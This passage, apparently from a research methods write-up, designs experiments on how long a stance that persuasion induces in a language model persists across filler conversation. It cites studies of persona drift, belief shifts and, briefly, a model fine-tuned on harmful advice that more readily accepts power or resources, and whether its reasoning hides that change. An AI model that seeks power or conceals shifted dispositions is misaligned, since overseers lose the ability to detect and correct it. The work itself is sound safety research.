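The recall check can also change the result if it comes before the probe. Du and colleagues had Mistral-7B recite the evidence from a long input and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt containing the recitation. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent. Similarly, a model that has just summarised the persuasive turns has a restatement of the argument right next to the probe. Running the recall check in a separate branch of the conversation avoids this.

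### Attention decay and persona drift

Researchers had already used dilution to explain why chatbots drift from an assigned persona, the character or manner a developer sets in the opening instructions (the system prompt). In *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other under different instructions, such as always replying in French. At each round, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question and checked whether the reply still followed the instruction. Compliance fell markedly within eight rounds, and the model gradually took on the other speaker's persona.

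Li and colleagues examined one attention head in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B. The system prompt's share of attention dropped sharply from one turn to the next but stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply. Added length alone does not explain this pattern, because the reply also adds tokens. The authors thought the other speaker's unfamiliar text caused the drops. They reported that falling attention and persona drift occurred together, but only hypothesized that one caused the other.

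A remedy called split-softmax raises the system prompt's share of attention from w to w^k, with k between 0 and 1. With k at 0.5, a share of 0.09 becomes 0.30. In tests, the method made the persona more stable but somewhat reduced accuracy on general knowledge questions. However, extra attention could strengthen an instruction even if lost attention had not weakened it. Xiang's work supports this caution. In conversations of several turns, a boost that grew with length improved compliance no more than a constant boost of the same average size.

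Later papers treat attention decay as one of several possible causes of drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) lists it alongside sycophancy (the tendency to give replies that please the user) and a failure to suppress competing context. Subject matter also seems to contribute. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes earlier findings that models drift especially in conversations with vulnerable users or about the model's own nature.

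Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Personas?*, separated subject matter from length in conversations of more than 100 rounds. They gave seven models eight fictional personas, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. Users either interviewed the character about its life and opinions throughout or made ordinary requests, such as for travel plans or a shortbread recipe. They cut copies of each conversation at ten points and added test questions, which works like a forked probe. They also ran every conversation without a persona as a baseline.

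The personas faded in both kinds of conversation, but faster among ordinary requests. There, replies were significantly less faithful to the persona by about the seventh round, while in the interviews they declined significantly only near the end. The difference remained when the researchers compared conversations with equal numbers of tokens, so length alone cannot explain it. Larger models kept their personas better but still drifted. All the conversations fitted well within the models' context windows, so truncation cannot be the cause.

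As the personas faded, the models returned to their usual behaviour instead of becoming erratic, which resembles the A-B-A pattern in a stance test. Luz de Araujo and colleagues call dilution of the persona description "one plausible explanation", but they did not measure attention. Restatement could explain much of the difference between the two kinds of conversation, because every interview answer gave the model another example of the character speaking. However, answers to questions about the character's own history and expertise got worse in both kinds of conversation, with no significant difference between them, which fits dilution better.

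These results also complicate the idea that unrelated chat mostly adds length, since requests for recipes and travel plans are typical filler. However, a persona affects the style of every reply, so once the model starts to slip, each ordinary answer about shortbread becomes a competing example, written without the persona. That answer contains nothing about geoengineering, so it provides no such example against a stance on that subject. Ordinary requests may therefore weaken a persona much more than they weaken a stance on a specific question, and rates of persona drift are a poor guide to how quickly an induced stance will fade.

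## Choosing conditions that separate distance, position and length

Filler placed after the persuasive turns increases both the distance and the context length, so either could cause a fall in the stance effect E. Because L = a + s + d, an experimenter who keeps the length of the persuasive turns, s, fixed cannot change the lead, the distance or the context length alone. For example, an extra 8,000 tokens of distance must either add 8,000 tokens to the context or replace 8,000 tokens of lead.

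He, Villavicencio and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in *MWE-ECL*, which tests whether a scene at the start of a document changes how a model reads an idiom at the end. After a scene in a warehouse full of dried beans, for example, a sentence about someone spilling the beans should refer to actual beans. As in a stance test, earlier text has to overturn the answer the model would otherwise give. The researchers put up to 128,000 tokens of neutral filler between the scene and the sentence. They state that this raises distance and total length together, so their main results cannot separate the two.

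### The same problem in population studies

Population researchers have long faced the same problem. A person's year of birth equals the current year minus their age, so no survey can compare people who differ in only one of the three. If older people support a policy more, ageing may have raised their support, or their generation may always have favoured it. Matsumoto and Kamrujjaman (2025) explain in *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* that adding any number to the estimated slopes for age and year of birth, and subtracting it from the slope for the current year, leaves the model's fit to the data unchanged.

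A stance test has the same structure. Suppose that E changes in a straight line with each of the three quantities:

E = b + αa + δd + λL

Here b is a constant, and α, δ and λ are the changes in E for each extra token of lead, distance and length. Replacing L with a + s + d gives:

E = (b + λs) + (α + λ)a + (δ + λ)d

The data determine α + λ and δ + λ, and therefore δ − α, but not α, δ or λ individually. For example, suppose E falls by one point for every 1,000 tokens of filler after the persuasive turns, but stays the same when the filler comes before them. Distance may account for the whole fall, but length could also cause it if a longer lead strengthens the stance just enough to cancel the loss from length when the filler comes first. Running more conversations would not distinguish these explanations.

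Plotting E against distance alone hides the confounding without removing it. An analysis that omits one of the linked variables assumes that its effect is zero, as *Time-to-event estimation of birth prevalence trends* points out in a discussion of autism rates.

Statistical software can also make the choice without the experimenter noticing. Ridge regression, for instance, favours small effects when several sets of slopes fit equally well. Matsumoto and Kamrujjaman show that this tends to push the slope for year of birth towards zero, because that variable takes more values than age or the current year. In a full grid of leads and distances, context length takes the most values, so ridge regression would tend to understate its effect.

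Curved effects are easier to detect. *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) notes that researchers have known since at least 1983 that only the linear parts of the three effects are inseparable. A dip in the middle of the context is curved, so a test can detect it without assuming anything about the slopes.

### Five layouts

The layouts below all use persuasive turns of 1,000 tokens. The last column shows how far through the input their midpoint falls.

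| Layout | Lead a | Distance d | Context length L | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 0 | 8,000 | 9,000 | 6% |
| 3 | 8,000 | 0 | 9,000 | 94% |
| 4 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 9,000 | 50% |
| 5 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 17,000 | 50% |

The five layouts form ten pairs, which fall into four groups according to what they hold fixed.

| Pairs | Held fixed | What still varies | Assumption that would isolate distance |
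|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2; 3 and 5 | Lead | Distance and length, by 8,000 each; relative position | Length and relative position have no effect |
| 2 and 3; 2 and 4; 3 and 4 | Length | Distance and lead, in opposite directions; relative position | Lead and relative position have no effect |
| 1 and 3; 2 and 5 | Distance | Lead and length, by 8,000 each; relative position | None, because distance does not vary |
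| 1 and 4; 1 and 5; 4 and 5 | Relative position of the midpoint | Lead and distance equally; length by twice as much | Lead and length have no effect |

The basic persistence test compares layout 1 with layout 2. Layout 3 has as much filler as layout 2, but the filler comes before the persuasive turns. If E is lower in layout 2 than in layout 3, the difference in lead could explain the gap, but total length could not, because both contexts contain 9,000 tokens.

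A weaker assumption still gives a range. Suppose the straight-line model holds, and neither a longer lead nor a longer context strengthens the stance. The fall from layout 1 to layout 2 can overstate the loss due to distance, because it includes any loss due to length. The gap between layouts 3 and 2 can understate it, because the long lead may already have weakened the stance in layout 3. The true loss from 8,000 tokens of distance lies between these two figures, which are equal if E is the same in layouts 1 and 3.

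Pairs of conditions with equal distances show whether lead and length matter in practice. An experimenter can't assume they are harmless, because whitespace alone in front of the evidence lowered accuracy in experiments by Du and colleagues.

Layouts 4 and 5 test the straight-line model. Under that model, E in layout 4 is the average of E in layouts 2 and 3, and a lower value suggests mid-context neglect. The model also predicts that E changes by the same amount from layout 3 to layout 5 as from layout 1 to layout 2. Primacy bias would make E fall more from layout 3 to layout 5, because persuasive text at the very start would keep some of its influence in layout 2 but not in layout 5. Estimating the curve for each quantity separately requires more layouts, such as all nine combinations of the three leads and three distances.

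In layout 1, the persuasive text fills the whole input, so it benefits from being both first and last, even though its midpoint is at 50 per cent. Only layouts 4 and 5 place the persuasive text in the middle, with filler on both sides.

He and colleagues ran a small pilot that resembles the comparison of layouts 2, 4 and 3. They moved the scene within a document of fixed length and tested idioms that Qwen3.6-35B misread without the scene. With 32,000 tokens of filler, a scene at the start corrected 90 per cent of these misreadings, while a scene in the middle or late in the document corrected 70 per cent. With 8,000 tokens, the start and late positions both reached 90 per cent and the middle position reached 70 per cent. If only distance mattered, the late position would have done best at both lengths. But the pilot had only 20 items, so each gap reflects a difference of only a few answers.

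### A neutral arm for every layout

Each layout needs its own neutral arm, with the same lead, distance and filler as its persuaded arm, so five layouts require ten kinds of conversation. If an experimenter ran the neutral arm only in layout 1, E in the other layouts would include the filler's own effect on the model's answers.

Models can change their answers without any persuasion. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) simulated populations of language models in which opposing campaigns tried to shift opinion on eight health claims. With no campaign, the average stance still drifted by −0.15 to +0.15, depending on the claim. For a claim about the MMR vaccine, this drift made up roughly two fifths of the raw change when the campaigns competed.

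The amount of neutral conversation also affects a model's answers. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, asked three small models 999 yes-or-no questions, either immediately or after 5 to 20 turns. In one condition, these turns contained only procedural confirmations. These confirmations improved DeepSeek-7B's accuracy, and the improvement grew as they accumulated. They lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at first but raised it by the longest conversation. A neutral arm of one length would therefore be a poor baseline for a condition of another length.

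Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) show in *Reading Too Much into Context* how the choice of baseline changes an estimate. They had five models read real Reddit posts and then choose between two options, such as remote or office work. Neutral text about work raised the preference for remote work by 7.87 percentage points compared with no added text. Using the neutral text as the baseline therefore made posts favouring remote work look less influential and posts favouring the office look more influential. These figures come from only five workplace situations, but agents in *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) also changed how long they spent on web tasks after reading neutral text of matched length.

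The gap between the two sets of posts was 27.83 points whichever baseline Zheng and colleagues used. This suggests that a second persuaded arm, arguing for the model's original answer A, could replace the neutral arm. Subtracting this arm's rate of B from the first arm's removes any shift that the filler causes equally in both. But the difference does not show which set of arguments had the effect, and arguments for A may have little effect if the model already strongly favours A.

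### When exposure and length grow together

If the lead and the distance are fixed, the experimenter can change the context length only by changing s, the length of the persuasive passage. A longer passage contains more persuasion, so the dose changes with the context length.

The experiments by Geng and colleagues have this difficulty. GPT-5's shift rate was 54.7 per cent after ten rounds of debate, and 72.7 per cent when the other model argued one-sidedly with facts and data. Geng and colleagues also varied the persuasion from 2 to 10 rounds. Stated positions changed early, while behaviour kept shifting over the longer exchanges.

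In a separate experiment, models read 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens of political writing. Longer readings from conservative texts generally produced larger shifts. With progressive texts, a shift usually came early or not at all.

In both experiments, s and L grew together, and the probe came straight after the material. A larger shift after 80,000 tokens could therefore reflect more argument, a longer context or both. The experiments' definition of a belief shift would also count an effect of length alone.

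Two of their findings suggest that length was not the main cause. First, conservative texts moved stated beliefs to the right and progressive texts moved them to the left, whereas a general effect of length would have pushed answers the same way after both. Second, Grok 4 did not need a long context for a large shift in a reverse version of the masking test, which gave the models only the sentences most relevant to each survey question. Its shift rate was 90 per cent after full conservative texts, 77 per cent with the ten most relevant sentences and 90 per cent with the 50 most relevant. Each rate rests on about 30 answers, from three texts and ten questions.

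Geng and colleagues attribute the shifts mainly to the overall framing of a text. All their conditions have a distance close to zero, and they acknowledge that persistence remains untested.

A modified design could separate the number of persuasive rounds from the length of the conversation by giving every conversation ten rounds, of which two, six or ten are persuasive and the rest neutral. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) used a similar substitution to study repetition. It took a prompt that repeated a word 30 times and replaced the repetitions with random filler of the same length. The probability of producing the word fell below one in a thousand in all four models tested, so length alone could not explain the effect of the repetitions.

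When the persuasion is split into several doses, each dose has its own distance from the probe. One continuous block is therefore easier to interpret in a first test of persistence. If the test is about repetition, the experimenter should record the distance of every dose and compare the spaced version with a single block of the same total length.

### When matching for distance changes the conclusion

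Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, studied human texts and used language models only as measuring instruments. In one analysis, Barenholtz removed a single earlier sentence at a time from works of fiction and TED talks, and measured how much worse a model then predicted a later passage. A few sentences seemed to matter far more than the others, with the five most influential accounting for 30 to 51 per cent of the total positive influence. This could mean that certain places in a text, such as its opening, anchor everything that follows.

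Barenholtz then compared sentences only with others at exactly the same distance from the passage, and found that the influential sentences had mostly been the recent ones. In the TED talks, the effect of position disappeared. In fiction, the first one or two sentences kept a small advantage, about a tenth of an average sentence's influence, perhaps because they introduce people and things that the text mentions again.

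Even exact matching on distance cannot separate position from length, because a sentence with more text before it also belongs to a longer context. The flat result therefore shows that position and length have no combined effect, which is the sum α + λ in the straight-line model. The two effects could cancel out, although it is simpler to suppose that both are small. The analysis covered 15 documents of each kind and contexts of 25 sentences, which is much less text than in most stance tests.

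In the same work, Barenholtz measured how much earlier text helps a model predict later words, beyond the help it gets from the same words in scrambled order. Across ten collections of writing and speech, this benefit per token fell roughly in inverse proportion to distance, up to about 1,000 tokens. If an argument's influence falls in a similar way, most of the decline happens early. Distances that grow by multiples, such as 500, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, would then show the shape of the decline better than equally spaced ones.

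The scrambled text was needed as a kind of neutral arm because the models' raw predictions also improved with context length on sequences of random tokens, along a curve much like the one for real language. Subtracting the scrambled-text result at each length removed this false pattern.

### Tokens, turns and share of the window

Eight thousand tokens of filler could be split into sixteen exchanges of 500 tokens or four of 2,000. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken conversation, found no meaningful relationship between the number of turns and performance. It describes turn count as a weak measure of the history a model has to process, because turn length is arbitrary.

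Counting tokens may not capture everything either. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gave small models lists of facts about what different people eat. Zhou measured how a model's internal state changed when the question was about the second fact instead of the first, and averaged this change over many lists. Adding the average change to the model's state during a question about the first fact of a new list often made the model give the answer for the second fact.

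Zhou then used filler to separate a fact's place in the list from its distance in tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B, the added change led the model to the fact with the matching place in the list 72 percentage points more often than to the fact at the matching token distance. The margin was smaller in the Gemma and Llama models. The lists were short, but the results suggest that the number of separate items between an argument and the probe could matter as well as the number of tokens.

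The persuaded and neutral arms should therefore match in both tokens and turns, and so should the filler in layouts 2 and 3. To find out whether the number of tokens or the number of turns matters, an experimenter can run layout 2 twice, once with sixteen short exchanges and once with four long ones.

Token counts also depend on the model. He and colleagues found that filler nominally 128,000 tokens long produced prompts of about 137,000 tokens for a DeepSeek model and 154,000 for a Qwen model. Experimenters should count tokens separately for each model and adjust the filler to match.

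For a single model, the share of the context window in use is the context length divided by a constant, so no experiment on that model alone can separate their effects. The choice between the two measures matters when comparing models with different window sizes. Matching token counts is better for studying what happens after a given amount of conversation, and matching shares is better for studying behaviour near a model's limit.

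In either case, the layouts should reach the lengths at which people will use the model. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues with neutral filler, one Qwen model did only 4 points worse with the problem in the middle than at the end at 8,000 tokens, but about 30 points worse at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. A test that stopped at layout 4 could have missed such a change.

### The minimum design

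Long contexts are expensive because the model must process everything that comes before each probe. Neergaard and colleagues did not test closed commercial models because they could not afford the tokens. Testing one question in all five layouts takes 45,000 tokens of context in each arm, or 90,000 for both. With 100 questions and five repetitions, the total is 45 million tokens.

Layouts 1, 2 and 3 are the best choice when money is short. They use 38,000 tokens per question across both arms, which reduces the total to 19 million. Comparing them shows whether filler weakens the stance, and whether it does so more when placed after the persuasive turns than before them. Dropping layout 1 as well would save only 2,000 tokens per question and leave the starting value of E unmeasured.

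This smaller design cannot detect a dip in the middle of the context or check the straight-line model. If there is enough compute to add one layout, layout 4 is the best choice, because it tests for the dip with about half the compute of layout 5. Removing the neutral arm would halve the compute for any design, but the arm should stay, because without it a change in B between layouts could come entirely from the filler.

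## Writing and checking the filler

Filler makes up most of the text in the longer layouts, including 8,000 of the 9,000 tokens before the probe in layout 2. It should add distance and length without affecting the stance in any other way, but every common kind of filler also changes something else. The experimenter has to choose filler with the least harmful side effects, keep those effects the same in both arms, and measure them before the main experiment.

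### What each kind of filler adds

| Filler | What it controls for | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions and answers | Tokens, turns, speaker roles and chat style | More examples of the model's usual manner; subjects that may colour the next answer |
| Varied prose | Tokens of ordinary, meaningful text | Long passages with no exchange between speakers |
| Repeated text | Tokens | A pattern that can itself change the answers |
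| Placeholder Latin or made-up words | Tokens with almost no subject matter | Text unlike any normal conversation |
| Whitespace | Tokens with almost nothing to read | A strange format that can disrupt the answer |
| Masked tokens | The numbering of positions | A gap in the numbering that training never contained |
| Shuffled real conversation | Tokens, vocabulary, format and style | Broken order, plus any arguments in the original |

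Unrelated questions and answers are the best default filler for a stance test, because they resemble what comes between an argument and a later question in real use. In the comparison described earlier, whitespace and masking lowered scores more than visible text did. Shuffling is safe only for the filler, because a shuffled copy of the persuasive turns still contains the arguments and so cannot serve as a neutral comparison.

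Meaningless text can still have a large effect. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 17 kinds of filler. In one setting with ten worked examples in the prompt, about 100 tokens of placeholder Latin cut a model's accuracy by 89.9 points. In *Score × Decoder* (2026), a countdown from 10 to 1 improved the judgements of a model without chat training, while a row of dots had much less effect. The paper suggests that countdowns are so common in training text that the model treats them as meaningful.

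Ordinary prose can barely lower performance by comparison. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025) put shuffled passages from books before science and technology questions, and most models performed about equally well at every length.

### Steady averages can hide changed answers

A filler can leave a model's average score almost unchanged while altering many individual answers. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) asked eight models questions from four standard tests, 20 times each with 10,000 tokens of made-up words before the question and 20 times without. GPT-5.4's overall accuracy on one of the tests, MMLU-Pro, fell by only 2.1 points with the filler. Its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of the questions fell by about 26 points, but gains on other questions hid much of that loss.

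Random tokens, web pages and exchanges about other questions also produced such changes, which tended to grow with the length of the text. The affected questions differed from model to model, so an experimenter can't look up in advance which ones will be affected. Models changed somewhat more on questions where they were already uncertain, but this uncertainty did not predict the direction of the change.

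This matters more for stances than for test scores because a stance test may use only a few disputed questions, which leaves little chance for gains and losses to cancel. Putting the same filler in both arms removes any shift that is equal in both. But persuasion may lower a model's confidence in its answer, and the filler could then move the persuaded arm more than the neutral one. Using several filler texts (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang used ten) reduces the risk that a quirk of one text decides the result.

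Their main measure, instability, is the average size of the change per question, ignoring its direction:

Instability = (1/N) × Σ |rate with filler − rate without filler|

Because the measure ignores the direction of a difference, chance alone makes it positive. If a model answers B half the time with or without filler, and the experimenter collects 20 answers in each condition, the two rates of B will still differ by about 13 percentage points on average. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang estimated this noise by drawing sham "filler" and "no filler" groups from the no-filler answers alone, then subtracted this estimate. A stance test can use the same correction, with the rate of B in place of accuracy.

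### A matching procedure

The easiest way to match the two arms is to give them exactly the same filler in the same order. Layouts 2 and 3 can also share a filler text, placed after the persuasive turns in one and before them in the other. The following steps produce a suitable set:

1. Collect about twice as many exchanges as the test needs, each with one user message and one reply from the tested model. Generate each reply in an otherwise empty conversation.
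2. Remove everything on the disputed issue and on neighbouring ones. For geoengineering, that means excluding weather, energy and the risks of new technology as well as climate. Also remove exchanges in which someone concedes a point, since they demonstrate the behaviour under test.
3. Count the tokens with the tested model's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and swap exchanges until the total is right.
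4. Match the form of the surrounding conversation, including the speaker roles, the length of the messages and the use of lists, headings or code.
5. Make several such sets, and use each set in both arms of the same question.

Step 2 should cover format as well as subject. Zhang and colleagues hid a maths problem among other text and graded this filler by how closely it resembled the task. A test of stances could grade its filler in the same way, using neutral exchanges, unrelated disputes and related disputes. A drop in E that appears only with the two kinds of dispute would suggest competition between issues.

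Counting characters instead of tokens can cause large errors when comparing different kinds of text. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, 10,000 tokens of made-up words took up about 21,000 characters, or 2.1 per token, compared with Anthropic's estimate of 3.5 for English. At those rates, 30,000 characters would hold about 14,000 tokens of made-up words but 8,600 of English. The paper also used one model's tokenizer to set the context length for all eight models, so the others probably received somewhat different lengths. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* avoided this problem by sizing each filler for the model under test.

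The model can write its replies in the filler live, or they can be prepared in advance. An induced stance or a change of tone can affect live replies, and the two arms will then no longer contain the same filler. Prepared replies prevent this, but they remove one way a stance might persist in real use. They are therefore better for isolating the effect of distance, though live replies give a better estimate of what happens in practice.

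### How ContextEcho used forked probes

*ContextEcho*, which Ding and colleagues released in May 2026 and later revised, shows how much the choice of comparison text matters. It measured a model's manner rather than its opinions. For example, a chatbot tends to say that it has no favourite programming language, but after a long programming session it may answer "Python".

*ContextEcho* used forked probes. Each probe went to a copy of the conversation, which the experimenter then discarded, so one session could supply measurements at many points. In a stance test, even the probe straight after the persuasive turns should be forked.

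Ding and colleagues put each probe to the model after a real session and after filler. A judge, which was another language model, scored each answer from 0 for an unhedged personal claim to 3 for the full assistant manner. The drift gap is:

Δ = (1/n) × Σ (J_filler − J_session)

The sum runs over n questions, and each J is the average score for one question in one arm, usually over ten wordings. A positive gap means the real session moved the model further from its usual manner than the filler did. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 2.23 after the filler and 1.40 after the session, so its gap was 0.83. The stance effect, E, has the same structure but uses rates of B instead of the judge's scores.

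The filler matched the session's character count and turn structure. The paper calls it placeholder Latin in one place and neutral prose in another. It also says that matching the character count matched the token count, which is unlikely to be exactly true if the filler was placeholder Latin.

The main comparison covered 23 models and one real session, with 12 measurement points for all but one model. The gaps ranged from −0.15 to +1.00 and were at least 0.30 for 17 models.

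Each probe began with a sentence asking the model to set the coding task aside. To test whether this sentence caused the drift, Ding and colleagues removed it from both arms for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a gap of 1.18 remained. But the sentence did lower the score after the real session by 0.9 points on the question about programming languages. A stance test that puts a similar sentence between the filler and the probe should word it identically in both arms.

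As a control, they also asked 22 of the models five factual questions, such as 7 times 8 and the capital of France. The gap was zero for 21 models and −0.20 for the other, whose provider had returned some empty answers. The real session had therefore not disrupted every kind of answer. These questions are a weak control, though, because a model answers them the same way nearly every time and they don't involve a preference. A stance test needs control questions to which the model's answers vary.

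### What the real sessions had in common

The first version used three real sessions. The revised version expanded the collection to 57, from 29 people who had used AI programming tools for their own work. Ding and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5, comparing the real session with several other texts.

| Comparison text | How much further the real session moved the score |
|---|---|
| Main filler | 0.165 |
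| Placeholder Latin | 0.200 |
| No earlier text | 0.684 |
| Shuffled real session | 0.018 |
| Unrelated real session | 0.013 |

The last two differences are indistinguishable from zero. A shuffled session, or one from another person's project, moved the model about as far as its real history did. The shift therefore came from the kind of text in the input, and the session's particular events added little. An experimenter who used only the Latin filler for comparison could have mistaken the shift for an effect of the session's history.

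The table also shows that the content-free text affected the score. If the figures cover the same sessions and questions, placeholder Latin alone lowered the score by about 0.48 points compared with no earlier text, roughly 70 per cent of the whole shift. A researcher who compared a long conversation only with an empty one would attribute all 0.68 points to the conversation's content.

The closest equivalent in a stance test is a distance-matched filler condition, a comparison conversation with the same number of tokens and turns between the compared text and the probe. The results suggest taking the filler from real conversations of the same kind. If the persuaded model's conversation includes a long programming session, the comparison conversation should include one too.

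The shift also came early. In one session, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step (one message). Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap at step 5 but also reached 0.68 by step 25, while Opus 4.1 did not drift within 1,500 steps. Across the 57 sessions, the gap was 0.041 smaller in the last third of a session than in the first.

However, most of these measurements used a fixed-size window of the session, so the input did not keep growing. A check with full-length inputs found a change of 0.01 from beginning to end, but its 95 per cent interval ran from −0.17 to +0.18, so it could have missed a change as large as the average gap. The results are therefore stronger evidence about the kind of text than about length.

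Five judge models scored Sonnet 5's answers. Their estimates of its average gap ranged from −0.116 to +0.166, so they differed in sign, and the consensus was +0.037. Other tested models drifted far more, including Claude Opus 5 with a gap of 1.20, but GPT-6 showed almost no gap.

Two judges also scored 190 answers from the earlier comparison of models. They gave the same score 61 per cent of the time, yet both found an average gap of 0.32. Some apparent disagreements came from small samples. One judge put Haiku 4.5's gap at +0.80 and the other at −0.20 when there were five answers per arm, but they found +0.90 and +0.82 when there were 125. A forced choice between A and B avoids most of this problem, but a test that scores free text needs at least two judges and enough answers to compare them.

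### A padding effect that vanished

Tanner's *Measuring What Persists* (June 2026) illustrates the danger of repeated filler. Tanner tested Ada, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet with a 4,200-token description of its character. The study collected 50 answers to each of three questions about Ada's identity and work, and mainly measured how much the first ten tokens of the answers differed between questions.

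Tanner lengthened the context by repeating a block of bureaucratic text. The distances between the questions fell from 0.8326 to as low as 0.7932 at about 143,000 tokens, which looked like Ada's character fading. Tanner later repeated the test with varied bureaucratic text, up to 150,000 tokens. Every distance stayed at 0.8326, matching to eight decimal places, and Tanner withdrew the claim that length had caused the drift.

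That constant value, the square root of ln 2, is the highest the measure can go. The distance is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions, P and Q, with their average, M:

JSD = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

If answers to the two questions never share an opening, then wherever P is above zero, Q is zero and M is half of P. Every logarithm is then ln 2, and so is the sum. A reading of 0.8326 means only that no opening appeared for both questions. Estimates from 50 random answers would normally vary a little from run to run, so agreement to eight decimal places is a sign that the measure is at its ceiling.

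The varied-text result cannot show that Ada kept its character. Claude Sonnet gave the same 0.8326 without the character description, so the reading could be the same even if Ada had lost its character completely.

The comparison between fillers is still informative. Looped text pulled the readings below the ceiling, which means some answers to different questions had begun to open the same way. For the lowest reading, the overlap was about 9 per cent, assuming the shared openings were equally common for both questions. Varied text of similar length did not have this effect. This is good evidence against using looped filler, but little evidence of how long a character or a stance lasts in varied text.

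Tanner also recorded the first word of the model's answers, which could be more informative. On two of the questions, Ada always began with "I" when given the character description, and the model always began with "This" without it. After about 155,000 tokens of looped text, Ada also began with "This". The first word can therefore distinguish the model's behavior with the description from its behavior without it, but Tanner has not repeated this measurement with varied text.

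An experimenter who suspects a similar effect can add a control for repetition. Besides random filler, *When More Becomes Less* used 30 copies of an unrelated word, which keep the repetition but remove the content. A stance test can do the equivalent by running the same layout with looped filler and again with varied filler.

### Filler that takes over the answer

Varied filler has its own risk, because the model may respond to its content. Kaplan reported a clear case in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026). Kaplan had fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, much of it subtly harmful, and measured how much less often the model then turned down extra power or resources. To see whether the model's reasoning hid this change, Kaplan replaced that reasoning with 256 tokens of filler.

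The first fillers were a plan for a trip to Kyoto and a passage about the water cycle. After the travel plan, most answers were about the trip instead of the question. Kaplan excluded these results and used a row of dots or one repeated sentence as filler instead. After either of these, the model answered the questions as usual.

This filler replaced the model's own thoughts between the question and the answer. In a stance test, filler comes before the probe, so it is less likely to displace the question. Kaplan's results are a reason to check for the problem, but they do not show that ordinary unrelated exchanges cause it.

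The dots and the repeated sentence may also have reduced the measured change. When three quarters of the training advice was harmful, the change was about 23 points with no reasoning, 15 with either filler and 5 with the model's own reasoning. The effect of filler is uncertain because its difference from no reasoning was statistically clear in only one of four comparisons.

Short exchanges can shift a model's manner as well. In *ContextEcho*, four messages about unit conversions or headings for notes raised Sonnet 5's average score from 1.54 to between 1.90 and 2.00. Reminding the model of its identity in messages with the same structure raised the score to 2.91, so content mattered too. Very brief filler exchanges could have a similar effect in a stance test, which is another reason to match the length and style of the messages.

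### Checks before the main experiment

A pilot with a small share of the questions can catch most of these problems. It should include the following checks:

1. Compare the token counts that the model's interface reports for the two arms, including any tokens it reads from a cache. Tanner had to correct a length check that left out cached tokens. A difference of more than about 1 per cent needs fixing.

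2. Ask the probe after the filler alone, with no persuasive or neutral turns. If one filler set gives a clearly different rate of B from the others, look for content that favours a side, and replace the set.

3. Read a sample of answers to make sure that they address the probe, and compare the number of missing answers in each arm. When Kaplan put 100 harmful medical exchanges before the questions, the model's positions barely moved, but it left 55 of 790 questions unanswered. With correct exchanges it answered them all.

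4. Run the neutral arm twice and subtract one result from the other. The true difference is zero, so about 5 per cent of the 95 per cent intervals should exclude it. On one set of questions, Kaplan found 2 out of 40. Run the compared arms on the same server if possible, because readings of an unchanged model differed by up to about 3 points between servers.

5. Calculate the smallest effect that the test could detect. For an 80 per cent chance of detection, this is 2.8 standard errors, so a standard error of 3 points gives 8.4 points. Halving it takes four times as many questions. If the pilot finds no difference between fillers, report the smallest range around zero that contains the 90 per cent interval. A range of ±3 points supports a claim of no important difference much better than ±15 does.

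6. Check that the measure has room to move. Straight after the persuasive turns, the persuaded arm should give B clearly more often than the neutral arm, but not almost every time. If the rate is 99 per cent, the stance could weaken considerably before the answers change. A graded answer, such as a rating from 1 to 7, may help, though it can reach a ceiling too. In one of Kaplan's comparisons, 97 per cent of the replies already had the top score.

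7. Ask both arms about an unrelated dispute on which the model wavers. A gap there suggests that the persuasive turns changed something more general, such as the model's readiness to agree.

8. Repeat one long layout with a different kind of filler, such as varied prose in place of questions and answers. If E falls with one filler and holds with the other at the same distance, then distance alone does not explain the fall.

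## Moving the persuasive turns within the conversation

With suitable filler, an experimenter can test the effect of position by moving the persuasive turns and changing nothing else. Every version of the conversation then contains the same words, so neither the amount of persuasion nor the total length can explain a difference in the stance effect, E. Lead and distance still change together, so a difference shows that placement matters but not which of the two is responsible.

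### The procedure

Layouts 2, 4 and 3 already put a 1,000-token block of persuasion at the start, in the middle and at the end of a 9,000-token conversation. A spread version divides the same material into four exchanges of 250 tokens, with 1,600 tokens of filler before the first exchange, between each exchange and the next, and after the last.

| Placement | Lead before the first persuasive exchange | Distance after the last | Average distance, counted from the end of each exchange |
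|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 8,000 | 8,375 |
| Middle | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,375 |
| End | 8,000 | 0 | 375 |
| Spread | 1,600 | 1,600 | 4,375 |

The middle and spread versions have the same average distance, so comparing them shows whether breaking up the argument matters.

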